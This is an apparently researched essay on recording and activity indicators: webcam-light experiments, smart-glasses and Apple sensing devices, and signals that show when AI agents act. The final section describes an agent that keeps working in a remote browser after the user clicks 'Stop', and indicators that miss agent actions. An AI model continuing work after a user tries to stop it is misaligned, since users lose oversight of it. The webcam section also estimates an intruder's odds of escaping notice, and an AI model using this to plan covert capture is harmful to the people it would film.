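In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues tested how often people notice a webcam light that comes on unexpectedly. They recruited 98 people through Craigslist, telling them only that the study was about how people perform tasks on a laptop. Each participant sat at a Toshiba laptop with a blue light beside the webcam lens and spent 10 to 15 minutes reading a passage, writing an essay, playing a puzzle game or watching a talk. At a random moment after the first five minutes, the webcam recorded for ten seconds with its light on. The participants then took a short reasoning test on paper in front of the same laptop, and the webcam recorded for another ten seconds.

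The researchers checked in three ways whether people noticed the light. They first asked whether anything unexpected had happened, without mentioning the webcam. Then they offered a list of possible events, including a light turning on, the webcam starting to record and the screen flickering. Finally, they watched the footage of the 94 people who allowed it, to see who had looked into the lens. In the computer task, 28 percent mentioned the light unprompted, 45 percent chose it from the list and 49 percent looked into the lens. In the paper task, the figures were 0, 5 and 4 percent.

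The list may have jogged people's memories, but it may also have led some to guess. The footage seems to support the 45 percent figure, although it starts when the light comes on, so it can't show how often people glance at the camera when the light is off. Of the 46 people who looked into the lens during the computer task, 33 did so immediately and the rest within four seconds. The light coming on probably caught their attention, in which case keeping it lit for longer would alert few others.

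People who noticed the light didn't necessarily understand it. Of the 44 who chose the light from the list, 20 did not also report that the webcam had begun recording. Some may have missed the instruction that they could choose more than one answer, so the number who misunderstood the light could be smaller.

Portnoff and colleagues then tested a more conspicuous signal with 81 new people, who all watched the talk before taking the paper test. For 37, only the light came on. For the other 44, a translucent red camera symbol also filled the screen and blinked three times, then shrank into a corner and kept blinking for the rest of the ten seconds. In each cell below, the first figure is for the computer task and the second for the paper task.

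| What people reported | Light only, first experiment | Light only, second experiment | Light and on-screen mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal, unprompted | 28% / 0% | 16% / 3% | 66% / 41% |
| The signal, chosen from a list | 45% / 5% | 41% / 5% | 93% / 59% |
| That the webcam was recording, chosen from a list | 34% / 5% | 38% / 5% | 25% / 18% |

The mark made people much more likely to notice the signal but did not clearly help them understand it. During the computer task, 41 of the 44 people noticed the mark, but only 11 of the 44 reported that the webcam was recording. Several remembered red arrows, blocks or shapes. The differences in the bottom row between people who saw the mark and those who saw only the light are small enough that they could be due to chance.

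The mark differed from the light in size, colour and movement, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. In a pilot, the researchers made the light blink once every two seconds, the fastest the laptop allowed, but this didn't help significantly. They drew the mark in software and acknowledge that an intruder with root access could remove it. An isolated processor like Apple's could protect such a mark, but Apple's dots are small and steady, so the 93 percent figure can't be applied to them.

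### Missing three captures in a row

An intruder who takes many pictures gives the victim more chances to notice. If the victim has a 45 percent chance of noticing each capture, the chance of missing three separate captures is 0.55³, or about 17 percent. If the intruder waits until the victim is near the laptop but busy with something else, the chance of noticing each capture may be only 5 percent. The victim would then miss all three about 86 percent of the time, and the intruder could make 13 captures and still be more likely than not to escape notice.

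Seeing the light does little to help a victim who doesn't realise it means the camera is recording. In the first experiment, 34 percent of participants reported a recording. At that rate, the chance that three captures during computer tasks all go unrecognised is about 29 percent, compared with a 17 percent chance that all three lights go unnoticed.

These figures assume that missing one capture doesn't affect the victim's chance of missing the next. But some people are probably more observant than others. In the extreme case, 45 percent of people would always notice the light, and the other 55 percent would miss all three captures. The experiments provide little evidence about which case is closer to the truth. Among people who were shown only the light, noticing it once did not reliably predict noticing it again, but very few noticed it a second time. Among those who were shown the red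 mark, there was some sign of a link, but it could be chance.

People would also notice the light less often as they got used to it. If the probability of noticing fell from 0.45 to 0.30 to 0.15 over three captures, the victim would miss all three about 33 percent of the time. That figure would stay the same even if noticing the first capture made someone more watchful, since that person has already noticed one.

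### What the laboratory leaves out

The participants used unfamiliar laptops for an hour at most and had no history of video calls on them that might have taught them to ignore the light. But anyone who saw it may have assumed that it was part of the study and nothing to worry about. The laboratory figures could therefore be too high or too low for people at home. The computer task also always came first, which the researchers admit was an oversight, so some of the drop during the paper task could be due to people getting used to the light.

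The result from the paper task is more worrying because a real intruder can see through the camera and choose when to record, and people do private things near a laptop they aren't using. In a separate online survey of 492 webcam owners in the United States, Portnoff and colleagues found that 41 percent were comfortable changing clothes in front of an open laptop and 28 percent using the toilet. Fewer than half of the laptop owners always closed the lid after use.

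Nineteen people in the survey had seen their webcam light come on when they weren't using the camera. Eighteen attributed it to normal behaviour or human error. They may well have been right, since programs turn on cameras for many harmless reasons, but they would presumably have reacted the same way if an intruder had turned on the camera. The other person's computer had a virus used to extort money, which turned on the webcam to frighten victims. That person covered the lens with black tape.

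Across the two laboratory experiments, 24 people said that a webcam had once turned on unexpectedly. Only 21 percent of them noticed the signal during the computer task, compared with 57 percent of those with no such experience. The researchers suggest that some had come to rely on other precautions, since this group was more likely to cover their lenses, but they suspect that another factor was also involved. The group is so small that the result is at most a hint that such experience doesn't make people more alert.

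The participants most often said they would cover the lens if their own webcam began recording unexpectedly. This is a good response that almost any laptop owner can carry out, but a bystander can't cover the camera on a stranger's glasses.

### Smart glasses in daylight

More people are now encountering recording lights on smart glasses. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites market research showing that worldwide shipments of smart glasses without displays roughly tripled from 2023 to 2024 and more than doubled in 2025. Many of the people these glasses record have probably never seen their recording light before.

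On 10 September 2026, Hamburg's data protection authority, which oversees Meta's services in Germany, published a technical and legal report on the Ray-Ban Meta glasses. It found the recording light hard to see in many surroundings, especially outdoors and in sunshine. According to Nicolaus (2026), in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen*, only people who were very close and looking almost head-on could regularly tell that the glasses were recording. *Smart glasses*, guidance from Luxembourg's data protection authority (CNPD), also warns that lighting and viewing angle can make such lights hard to see.

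The blink pattern also affects whether people notice the light. PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026) explains that both generations of the glasses blink during video. The first alternates between dim and bright, and the second between off and bright, which the regulator considered somewhat easier to see. When the first generation takes a photograph, the light flashes for about one second, so a bystander who looks up two seconds later will miss it.

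Germany's Federal Network Agency, which can ban disguised recording devices, had reached the opposite conclusion. It told the newsroom Correctiv that it had inspected several models at various distances and in various lighting conditions, and that a bystander could clearly recognise from up to five metres away that the glasses were recording. The agency would not let Correctiv see its records and had no plans to publish them (Nicolaus, 2026, *Debatte um Smart Glasses*). The Hamburg report doesn't specify its distances and viewing angles, so outsiders can't tell whether the two authorities tested the glasses under the same conditions.

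Hamburg's finding is more plausible for a sunny street, because a small white light has to compete with daylight. It also fits the experience of Engadget's reporter, who could see a partly hidden light up close but not outdoors. After the Irish data protection authority criticised the 2021 model, Meta increased the light's diameter, among other changes. Still, both German authorities seem to have examined mainly whether a person can see the light. An inspector who knows where to look has already completed the second and third steps, unlike a stranger reading a newspaper five metres away.

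The Hamburg authority also argues that people who see the light still aren't adequately informed about what is happening to their data, and that wearers would need to add pictograms or speak to them (quoted in Reuter, 2026, *Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken*). PPC Land traces part of this reasoning to a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice about body cameras at a Swedish transit authority. The court held that anyone being filmed must be told at the time who is filming them and what the footage is for, which is more than a blinking light can convey.

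### What wearers and bystanders think of the light

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed 293 bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses in mainland China. Before answering, everyone saw photographs of where the light is and read an explanation of what it means. Even with this help, only 41 percent of bystanders and 35 percent of wearers considered the light sufficient. The complaints correspond closely to the first three steps:

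| Complaint about the light | Bystanders | Wearers |
|---|---|---|
| Too small and easily overlooked | 42% | 43% |
| Invisible in bright surroundings | 39% | 34% |
| Meaningless to people unfamiliar with it | 38% | 44% |
| Easy to obstruct deliberately | 41% | 31% |

When the researchers asked which other signals people would like, only 6 percent of bystanders and 19 percent of wearers said the light was enough by itself. Many who rated it sufficient apparently still wanted another signal. More than 80 percent of the respondents had a degree, and the researchers recruited the bystanders through university mailing lists, so other people might answer differently. The survey measured opinions, so unlike Portnoff's experiments, it can't show how often anyone would notice the light in practice.

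Some people will miss a working indicator light because they are blind, looking elsewhere or absorbed in something. Bukhari, Sajid and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality*, asked eight people familiar with the technology to design signals for such bystanders. Seven students then rated five designs for situations such as sitting an exam, filling out a form at a bank or playing volleyball. They gave poor ratings to the two designs that used only an outward-facing screen. One student objected that a "recording in progress" message didn't show who or what the device was recording, or for how long.

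This evidence is very weak. The researchers calculated that they needed 28 participants but had only seven, who read descriptions without trying a prototype. None of the situations involved a blind bystander. The low ratings for visual signals are unsurprising, but the study can't establish which alternative would work best.

### Light, sound, shutter or a message to a phone

Sound was the most popular addition in the Chinese survey, with support from 72 percent of bystanders and 59 percent of wearers. But support was weaker when Wang and colleagues discussed specific designs with ten pairs, each made up of a researcher or designer and an experienced wearer. One wearer called a loud announcement during photography "so awkward". In Bukhari and colleagues' study, one design used a light and tone that grew more insistent when the glasses detected a bystander. The students ranked it low for ordinary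 situations but higher for situations in which they would be too busy to notice anything subtle. Sound also fails for people who are deaf or wearing headphones.

A shutter over the lens gives stronger assurance than a light. Bukhari and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people strongly preferred shutters to lights on body-worn cameras, because a visibly covered lens can't film. As with a laptop camera cover, bystanders don't have to trust any electronics. But they have to be close enough to see the lens, and a shutter doesn't cover the microphone. An open shutter shows only that the camera could be recording, and on glasses whose assistant uses the camera all day, the shutter would rarely be closed.

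The glasses could instead broadcast a radio message that makes nearby phones display an alert or vibrate. This might reach a blind person or someone absorbed in a book. In the interviews, it scored highest of the four alert methods for privacy protection (5.05 out of 7) but lowest for social acceptability (3.45). One wearer expected phone makers to block it. Bystanders would need a compatible phone with the right permissions, and in a crowded station they might get so many alerts that they turned them off. The alert also wouldn't identify who was recording. One of Bukhari's designs would alert only the person the wearer was looking at, but the glasses would then have to work out which phone belonged to that person, which creates another privacy problem.

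Despite its faults, a light is cheap and silent, and bystanders only have to notice it. When Wang and colleagues asked the pairs to choose signals for public places, 80 percent of both the researchers and the wearers chose a ring of light around the lens. They thought the alternatives were impractical among so many strangers. The wearers rated the ring's protection much higher than the researchers did, at 5.7 out of 7 compared with 3.9.

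None of these signals guarantees the fourth step. One wearer asked about alerts in general, "I know, but can I stop it?" Depending on the situation, between 52 and 80 percent of bystanders in the survey said they would avoid the camera, and 26 to 51 percent said they would ask the wearer to stop. These are intentions, and people may be less bold with a real stranger. In a meeting with colleagues, 35 percent expected to put up with the recording, perhaps because objecting at work can be risky.

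The interviewees gave their highest ratings for privacy protection to a system that would automatically disable recording in places such as changing rooms. It wouldn't depend on anyone noticing a signal, but satellite positioning can't tell one floor of a building from another, and people in the room wouldn't know that the system was protecting them.

The simplest proposal was for wearers to tell bystanders aloud that they were recording. In the survey, 60 percent of wearers favoured this, but only 35 percent of bystanders did. With a spoken warning, the wearer can explain who is filming and why, and bystanders can object before the recording starts. But it depends entirely on the wearer's honesty, and someone who has paid to have the light removed is unlikely to warn anyone.

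## What counts as recording when an AI system is sensing

Even an honest wearer may not know when to give that warning. Smart glasses can listen all day for a spoken command without saving anything they hear. A watch can delete all the audio it picks up but keep a written summary of the conversation. Whether either device is recording matters for premise 4, which requires the signal to stand for what people care about. One light can cover everything a laptop owner worries about because the camera is usually either off or filming. It is less obvious when a light should come on for an AI system that can watch all day and keep only its conclusions.

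### Five events that a light could mark

People use the word "recording" for at least five events:

1. The sensor has power.
2. A model processes the sensor's output, for instance to look for faces.
3. The device keeps derived data, meaning something the model has worked out, such as a name or a summary.
4. The device keeps raw data, meaning the pictures or sound themselves.
5. Data leaves the device.

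These don't always happen together. A video call sends pictures but usually doesn't store them, while a security camera with a memory card may store everything and send nothing. A manufacturer can tie a light to any of the five, but people who treat it as a general recording light will be wrong about the others.

A light that shows when the device has power works well for a laptop camera but is always on in a device that listens for a wake word. A light that shows when AI processing is happening has the same problem, and it also stays off while a camera without AI films the room. If the light shows only when the device is keeping raw data, it stays off throughout a livestream. If it shows when data is leaving the device, it stays off while someone's glasses film a stranger, even if the owner uploads the video that evening. Derived data is the hardest to mark because almost every device keeps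 some trace of what its sensors detect, even if it is only a line in a log.

Companies have made different choices about what to signal to people nearby:

| Product | Status | What turns on the signal | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple HomeView | On sale | Full sensor data reaching the main operating system | Recognising faces and voices |
| iPhone 18 Pro | On sale | Full sensor data reaching the main operating system | Listening for "Hey Siri" |
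| Apple Watch, Live Rewind | Beta | The wearer asking for the last 15 seconds as text | Holding recent sound in a buffer |
| Apple Watch, Siri Recap | Beta | No signal for bystanders | Listening, summarising and sending condensed text to Apple's servers |
| AirPods with cameras | Unreleased, press reports only | Images going to the cloud, or the cameras being active | Possibly analysing images on the device |
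| Meta's current glasses | On sale | Photographs, video, livestreams, shared video calls and Live AI | Listening for a spoken command |
| Meta's "super sensing" glasses | Prototype, press reports only | Reportedly nothing while the feature runs | Continuous audio and a photograph every few seconds |

### Why Apple leaves the light off

Apple's November 2026 post, as Tsai quotes it, describes ambient sensing as "using the microphone and camera to understand the surrounding environment" and to recognise enrolled users. The HomeView, which went on sale on 13 November, does this to show each household member their own calendar, messages and music. Its indicator light stays off while the camera sends a constant stream of frames to an exclave (one of Apple's isolated environments) that checks whether anyone is there.

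Apple's reason is that people couldn't tell background sensing from actual recording if the light were always on, as 송 (2026) explains in *애플, 표시등 없는 ‘앰비언트 모드’로 상시 감지…OS엔 메타데이터만 전달한다*, a Korean account of the post.

If a household makes 30 minutes of video calls a day on a HomeView that monitors the room for all 24 hours, there is about a 2 percent chance that a call is in progress at a random moment. A lamp that marked processing would be lit all day, so seeing it lit would not change that estimate. Under Apple's rule, a lit lamp means that full pictures or sound can reach the operating system.

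But an unlit indicator no longer means that the camera is off. By the definition in the first section, the HomeView's ambient mode is silent capture, since the sensor is active while the indicator is off. Apple would object that the device hasn't captured anything. It insists in its post that ambient sensing "must never record audio or video", which makes sense only if "record" means keeping or releasing raw data. A visitor who has learned from laptops that an unlit indicator means an idle camera will probably not know this distinction.

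Apple's light turns on when raw data passes from the exclaves to the main operating system, which doesn't correspond exactly to any of the five events. After that, an app could store the data, send it elsewhere or do neither, and the exclaves can't control which. Turning on the light at that point is cautious because it covers every later use of the pictures and sound.

Derived data can cross the same boundary while the light is off. Pogorelec gives two examples: whether the device has heard a particular sound and whether it has recognised an enrolled user. These reveal little, but Apple uses the same architecture for Siri Recap, where the derived data is the substance of a conversation. A rule that only separates raw data from derived data therefore treats a note that the doorbell rang the same as a note of what someone told their doctor.

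### Reported plans for earbuds and glasses

Apple is reportedly developing AirPods with cameras that would let Siri answer questions about what is in front of the wearer. SoundGuys, citing Bloomberg, reports that a small light will come on when the earbuds send visual data to the cloud. HotHardware's *Apple AirPods with Built-In Cameras for Hands-Free AI Hit Key Milestone* describes a light that comes on when the cameras are active. These descriptions differ if the cameras can be active without sending data to the cloud.

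According to Gizmodo, leaked code for an unreleased Apple device contains an "active" mode that captures images of 640 by 640 pixels and a "passive" mode that captures 320 by 320. Gizmodo takes the passive mode as a sign that Apple is experimenting with always-on sensing. There is also evidence that the device would do some of the processing itself, and a light that turns on only when data goes to the cloud would stay off during that processing. All of this could change before Apple sells the device. SoundGuys and HotHardware also doubt that bystanders would notice such a small light.

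Meta's stated reason for limiting its light closely resembles Apple's. According to IT之家's *Meta正研发“超级感知”智能眼镜，可连续录音并每隔几秒自动拍照* (2026), Meta argued in a 2025 policy paper that people would get used to a light that blinked for long periods and become less alert to someone taking a photograph. It therefore wanted to reserve the light for pictures and video that the wearer deliberately saves, and to leave it off during AI features. This is hard to reconcile with UploadVR's statement that the light pulses during Live AI, unless Meta had other AI features in mind. The prediction that people would get used to the light is plausible, but the laboratory experiments on webcam lights can't confirm it, because each participant saw the light for only ten seconds at a time.

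The "super sensing" prototype would take this policy much further. Taking a photograph every five seconds would produce 720 an hour. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the Financial Times reported that neither Meta nor the wearer would keep the raw footage, and that the plans could still change. IT之家 describes one proposal in which the glasses would extract information from the pictures and sound and upload it to Meta's servers. The wearer could then ask Meta's AI about it. Supporters inside the company think this reduces the privacy risk. Meta was also discussing whether to train its AI models on the data.

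The HomeView and the prototype glasses would both discard raw data, so a light that marks only raw data would stay off for both. But they are very different for a bystander, because the HomeView gives its own operating system a short list of results about the people in a room, while the glasses would build a searchable account of the wearer's day, including the people they met, on a company's servers.

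Meta could reportedly use a software update to add the feature to glasses it has already sold. People who had learned that an unlit indicator light meant the glasses weren't filming would then be wrong, even though the glasses would look the same.

Meta's present light doesn't show where the recordings go. Photographs and videos stay private unless the wearer shares them, but contractors sometimes review those that wearers share with Meta AI. A lawsuit alleges that workers in Kenya saw people undressing and using the bathroom. Even if the light worked perfectly during those recordings, the people in them couldn't have known from it that a stranger might watch.

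### A face recognised, but no picture saved

When a guest comes to dinner in a house with a HomeView, the device processes her image in steps described by Mac OTAKARA. The camera exclave detects her face, crops the picture around it and signals to the operating system that someone may be there. Another exclave turns the face into a print, a set of measurements that it can compare with those of enrolled users. The guest isn't enrolled, so the HomeView presumably can't identify her. The exclaves then discard the picture.

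The guest's host learned less about her from the device than from opening the door. If someone explained all this to her, she would probably say that the device had seen her but not that it had recorded her, because there is no picture of her for anyone to look at later.

An enrolled teenager might answer differently. Apple's promise to discard data covers pictures and sound, but the results go to the main operating system, which could keep them. A list of times at which the HomeView recognised him would show when he came home each night, and if his parents confronted him with it, he could fairly say that the device had recorded his movements. An intruder who controlled the kernel could presumably read the same results as they arrived and find out when the house was empty, without turning on the lamp.

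Glasses that recognised strangers would raise a different problem. IT之家 notes that in June 2026 Wired found code for an unreleased face recognition system in Meta's smart glasses platform, and that Meta then removed it. If glasses told the wearer a stranger's name and immediately deleted the picture, most people wouldn't call that a recording, but many would still mind it more than appearing in the background of a holiday photograph. A light that marked only recordings wouldn't alert people to this, however carefully a company defined "recording".

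### A conversation summarised and its audio deleted

Siri Recap is one of several listening features that Apple announced in September 2026 for the Apple Watch Series 12 and Ultra 4. It is off by default and takes notes on conversations while it runs. MacDailyNews' *How the always-listening Apple Watch protects privacy* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. A small model on the watch checks whether anyone is speaking.
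2. If so, the sound enters a protected buffer in the watch's exclave.
3. The watch encrypts the sound, sends it to an exclave on the wearer's iPhone and deletes its own copy.
4. The iPhone turns the speech into text, cuts the text to less than half its length and deletes the sound.
5. The iPhone sends the shortened text, with some context such as calendar events or a rough location, to Apple's servers, which write the summary and send it back.

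Apple says that its servers don't store the text and that outside experts can check this. Summaries that the wearer doesn't save can be deleted automatically after up to seven days.

Siri Recap therefore involves every event on the list except keeping raw data, which the devices hold only briefly. Apple concludes that there is nothing to hand over if anyone asks for a recording, "because no recording exists". It compares the summary to notes someone might jot down after a conversation. But Rijo (2026) points out in *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations* that people nearby get no cue that the feature is running. *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day* (2026) similarly concludes that the design protects the wearer's data but gives bystanders no indicator and no way to consent.

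Cox (2026), in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, describes wearing the watch over the Thanksgiving weekend and then to a café. He chatted with the barista, who had no idea the watch was listening. About ten minutes later a summary appeared, which included how the barista had bought a video game cheaply. The watch also summarised the barista's conversations with other customers, including the city where somebody's girlfriend's family lived. At home it had summarised a therapy session Cox's partner was having.

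According to Apple's documentation, Siri Recap prioritizes conversations the wearer is taking part in. Cox was testing a beta version, which he had deliberately set to run all day, so his experience may not be typical, but it is good evidence that the priority rule can fail. It also weakens the comparison with jotted notes, because Cox was busy typing and couldn't have written down the details in the summaries that he hadn't consciously heard.

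Cox says the watch recorded the barista, and writes that by any reasonable social expectation the conversation wasn't meant to be recorded and saved. The barista would probably agree, because his words were saved without his knowledge. The blogger Dr. Drang, whom Tsai (2026) excerpts in *Audio Intelligence*, asks whether a transcription isn't itself a kind of saving, and mocks Apple for writing that sound "flows" into the chip.

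Deleting the audio protects the barista in some ways. Nobody can play his voice to his employer, and a summary is weaker evidence than a recording if he denies having said something. Wiley Hodges, another writer in Tsai's collection, credits Apple with ruling out both audio recordings and detailed transcripts, although the feature still makes him uneasy. But Apple also warns that summaries may be incomplete or wrong. If a summary wrongly attributed a remark to the barista, he couldn't use the deleted audio to clear himself.

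### A buffer that the device keeps overwriting

A device with a ten-second buffer holds the last ten seconds of sound, continuously replacing the oldest part with new sound. Ten seconds is about 25 words at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute. Apple's Live Rewind holds 15 seconds, or nearly 40 words. 9to5Mac quotes Apple as saying that the feature replaces old sound continuously "so audio doesn't accumulate". When the wearer presses the watch's crown twice, the iPhone transcribes the buffered sound.

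If the wearer doesn't press the crown, the words are gone within 15 seconds. Few people would say that the watch had recorded them, just as few would say it of a companion who half heard the wearer and could repeat the last sentence. If the wearer presses the crown, the watch shows what they said word for word, and most people would probably call that a recording. The text disappears about 30 seconds after the screen dims unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it.

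So whether someone has been recorded can depend on a decision the wearer makes after that person has finished speaking, and no signal can reflect that decision in advance. Apple's watch gives a signal only when the wearer presses the crown. It then plays a chime, even in silent mode, and displays an animation and a microphone mark. Nick Heer, also in Tsai's collection, has the impression that the feature runs constantly in the background and gives no notice until the wearer presses the crown. The chime comes in time for the speaker to object or ask the wearer not to save the text, but too late for them to choose their words. An earlier warning would have to be on whenever the buffer was running, which might be all day.

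The chime is a reasonable compromise for occasional use. Someone who wanted a full transcript of a meeting would have to press the crown four times a minute, and everyone would hear the chimes. But this protection depends on a short buffer. A ten-minute buffer would hold about 1,500 words, enough to let a wearer decide at the end of a private conversation to keep all of it.

"Hey Siri" works on the same principle. According to 송, the iPhone 18 Pro waits until the microphone mark is visible before releasing the buffered sound, including the wake phrase, to the operating system. The released sound therefore begins slightly before the mark appears. This is harmless when the extra sound is only the user's own command, but it means even Apple's protected indicator doesn't cover all the sound the phone releases.

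The chime can also create a false impression of the watch's other feature, Siri Recap, which can run all day and has no chime. One commenter on Tsai's blog noticed that technically minded people had overlooked Siri Recap when they defended Apple by saying that the watch gives an alert and keeps only 15 seconds.

### Should derived data turn on the light?

Apple and Meta are right that a light tied to all processing would soon become useless. Some processing also gives bystanders no reason to worry, such as when Apple's watch listens for sirens, alarms and doorbells to help people who are deaf or hard of hearing. John Gruber, again in Tsai's collection, thinks devices that listen all day are inevitable and would rather see Apple set an example with limited ones. He also approves of restricting Siri Recap to a watch on someone's wrist, so that nobody can leave a phone in a meeting room and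 collect summaries of what others say.

The light may need to turn on for derived data as well as raw data, because a transcript of a conversation can do as much harm as a recording, and sometimes more. An hour of continuous speech contains about 9,000 words, which take up roughly 55 kilobytes as text. Uncompressed audio of modest quality would take up about 115 megabytes, some 2,000 times as much. The text loses the speaker's tone of voice but keeps the admission or insult that could get them fired. A computer can also find a name in a year of somebody's transcripts almost instantly, while a person would need weeks to listen to the conversations.

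A better rule might depend on what someone could learn about a person from the data that leaves the exclaves. The signal would stay off if the exclaves reported only that a siren had sounded, and come on if they released someone's words. Apple could probably implement this, since it already audits each channel out of the exclaves and specifies what may pass through. The rule would be harder to apply to faces. If a HomeView lit its lamp whenever it recognised a resident, the lamp would be on most evenings, so Apple might want to exempt people who had agreed to enrol. Visitors would then find it even harder to work out what the lamp meant.

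Under this rule, a watch running Siri Recap would have to show its signal during every conversation it summarised. In a café full of such watches, people might well stop noticing the signals, as Meta predicts. This objection is weaker here than for the HomeView, because the watch's signal would correctly show that it was taking notes, while a HomeView lamp that was always on wouldn't show whether a call was in progress. A more practical problem is that a watch's screen faces its wearer and may be under a sleeve. A second colour for derived data wouldn't solve this, and many participants in the webcam experiments didn't understand even one light.

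Apple signals Siri Recap only to the wearer, whom the watch notifies when the feature starts or stops on a schedule. The company evidently considers this worth knowing, but for everyone else it relies on advising owners to consider those around them when conversations might be private. In Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026), Glenn Fleishman describes a gym whose signs ask members to keep other people out of their videos. A member filming with a phone can see who is in the picture, but a member wearing the watch has no similar way of knowing whose words it will summarise.

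The law may be a constraint as well as manners. *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch’s Always Listening AI Features* (Cox, 2026) reported on 7 December that state officials were examining Siri Recap and Live Rewind. According to AppleInsider's *Apple Watch owners face a legal gray area when using Audio Intelligence* (2026), the watch's owner is responsible for complying with state wiretapping laws, which vary greatly. One of Tsai's commenters doubts that legislators ever considered a secret transcript with no accompanying audio. If a court decided that such a transcript counts as a recording, an owner in a state that requires everyone's consent might need the barista's consent before ordering coffee.

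## Signals that an AI agent, and not a person, is acting

Premise 1, that the activity cannot happen without producing the signal, is much harder to satisfy for the actions of an AI agent than for cameras. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software, accounts or machines rather than only answering. It can send an email or buy a train ticket using the same programs, accounts and network connection as its owner. No part of the computer runs only when an AI is acting, so there is no power line on which a manufacturer could put a light. By contrast, an Apple Watch has to use its microphone to summarise a conversation, so Apple could at least attach a signal to the sound the microphone collects.

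### Why hardware can show that a person acted

When a person presses a key, an electrical contact closes and the keyboard sends a code to the operating system, which passes it to the program in use. An agent's keystroke starts in software, when a program instructs the operating system to type a letter. The program in use receives much the same message either way. Often there are no keystrokes. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* explains that Claude, the company's AI model, uses a direct connection to a service such as Gmail if it can, then a browser, and clicks around the screen only as a last resort.

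The operating system could mark keystrokes that came from a program, but people also use programs to type. On a Mac, the Accessibility permission lets Claude click and type, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*. Software for people with disabilities uses the same permission. A light that came on for every software-generated click would also come on for someone who controls a computer by voice.

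Showing that a person acted is easier than showing that an AI agent did, because a person can do something physical that software can't. A security key, for example, is a small device with a touch sensor and a secret code. When its owner logs in to a website, the site sends a random number, and the security key waits for a touch before signing it. The site then checks the signature. Malicious software on the computer can't touch the sensor, no matter how many times it requests a signature.

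A touch on a security key doesn't show who touched it, although a key with a fingerprint reader comes closer. It also covers only one event. If someone logs in with a touch and an agent then takes 200 actions in the same session, the website has evidence of a person only for the login.

Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2009) tried to narrow this gap in *Not-a-Bot*, a system meant to reduce spam. A protected program on the sender's computer certified that someone had typed or clicked shortly before the computer sent a message. Malware could still send its own message while the owner was typing, but could no longer send thousands overnight.

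Even perfect proof of a keypress might not establish what people want to know, which is the concern of premise 4. If an agent writes a letter of complaint and its owner reads it and presses "send", the proof would show that a person acted, but not whether a person wrote the letter. The same kind of proof may be enough for a bank, which needs to know who authorised a payment.

The problem gets worse when the agent runs in a remote data centre. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as always-on agents that each have their own computer. A dot can keep working between conversations, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, so its owner's laptop may be closed at the time. The laptop can show only what OpenAI's servers report. Hardware in the data centre could sign a statement about the software it is running (attestation), but the user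 would still depend on a message sent from the data centre.

### What browsers and operating systems show

Companies use software rather than hardware to tell users when an agent is acting. The products below display or record the agent's activity in different layers of the system.

| Agent | Signal | What displays or records it | What the signal can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini auto browse | Glowing tab, icon and list of steps | The Chrome browser | Work in a remote browser |
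| Claude in Chrome | Coloured group of tabs | Chrome, as instructed by Anthropic's extension | Work outside Chrome |
| Claude Code controlling a Mac | A notification at the start of each turn and another at the end | macOS, at the request of Anthropic's software | Most of the time in between |
| Agents in the Windows agent workspace | A separate account | Windows | Agents that use the owner's account |
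| ChatGPT cloud browser | Questions and results in the conversation | OpenAI's servers and app | Anything OpenAI doesn't report |

Google's signals are the most conspicuous. 9to5Google (2026) reported that when Gemini, the company's AI model, takes over a tab in Chrome, the browser puts a glow around the tab and lists each step in a side panel. The user can click "Take over task" at any time. A web page can't normally draw outside its own area of the window, so a malicious page that misleads the agent shouldn't be able to remove the indicator from the tab, although software that controls Chrome itself could.

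The glow shows only what happens in that browser. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* explains that Gemini Spark, an agent that can use the feature, may switch to a remote browser if the user turns off the computer before the task is finished. It may also switch after the user clicks "Stop" in the side panel, because that button stops only the browsing and Gemini then looks for another way to continue. To cancel the whole task, the user has to click a different "Stop" in Spark's text box. Someone who sees the glow disappear could therefore believe the agent has stopped when it is still working in a remote browser, which is equivalent to silent capture by a camera.

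According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, the company's browser extension puts the tabs Claude opens into a separate group with its own colour, so that users can distinguish them from their own. The colour shows which tabs Claude is using, but not necessarily whether it is acting in them at that moment.

When Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, controls a Mac, macOS displays the notification "Claude is using your computer · press Esc to stop". The notification appears when Claude first uses the computer in each turn, and another appears when it finishes. Other apps also disappear from the screen while Claude works, which is easy to notice.

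When an AI agent moves the pointer across the screen, anyone sitting there can see that it is acting, although nobody designed this as a signal. In September 2026, Anthropic let Claude work in the background in its desktop app (Android Authority, 2026). On recent versions of macOS, Claude no longer takes over the pointer or keyboard by default. People can keep working more easily, but they now need a signal designed to show them what Claude is doing.

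In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Microsoft announced that Windows would give agents their own accounts and a separate workspace with its own desktop. Windows already records which account does what, and administrators can follow an agent's actions in its usual event logs, according to Microsoft (2025). An account name is harder to tamper with than a coloured border because the operating system assigns it and the agent's account is a standard one without administrator rights.

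Because of the separation, users of the preview version who tried to shut down while an agent was active could see a warning that "Someone else is still using this PC". Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) lists this as a known issue, but the warning was arguably one of the clearest signals any of these products gave.

Microsoft aims to make an agent's actions "observable and distinguishable from those taken by a user" and to let Windows verify them with a tamper-evident log, but it does not present either as a finished feature. The workspace was off by default, and the separate account labels only agents that run inside it. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's computer use has no such barrier between the agent and the user's applications. Premise 1 therefore fails for Windows as a whole, even if the workspace correctly labels every action inside it.

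Users see less of what an agent does when it runs in a data centre. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a remote browser that works on public websites, continues after the user leaves the conversation, and pauses when it needs confirmation. The final screenshot can occasionally be blank even though the task succeeded, so a user who relied on it might repeat a request that ChatGPT had already sent.

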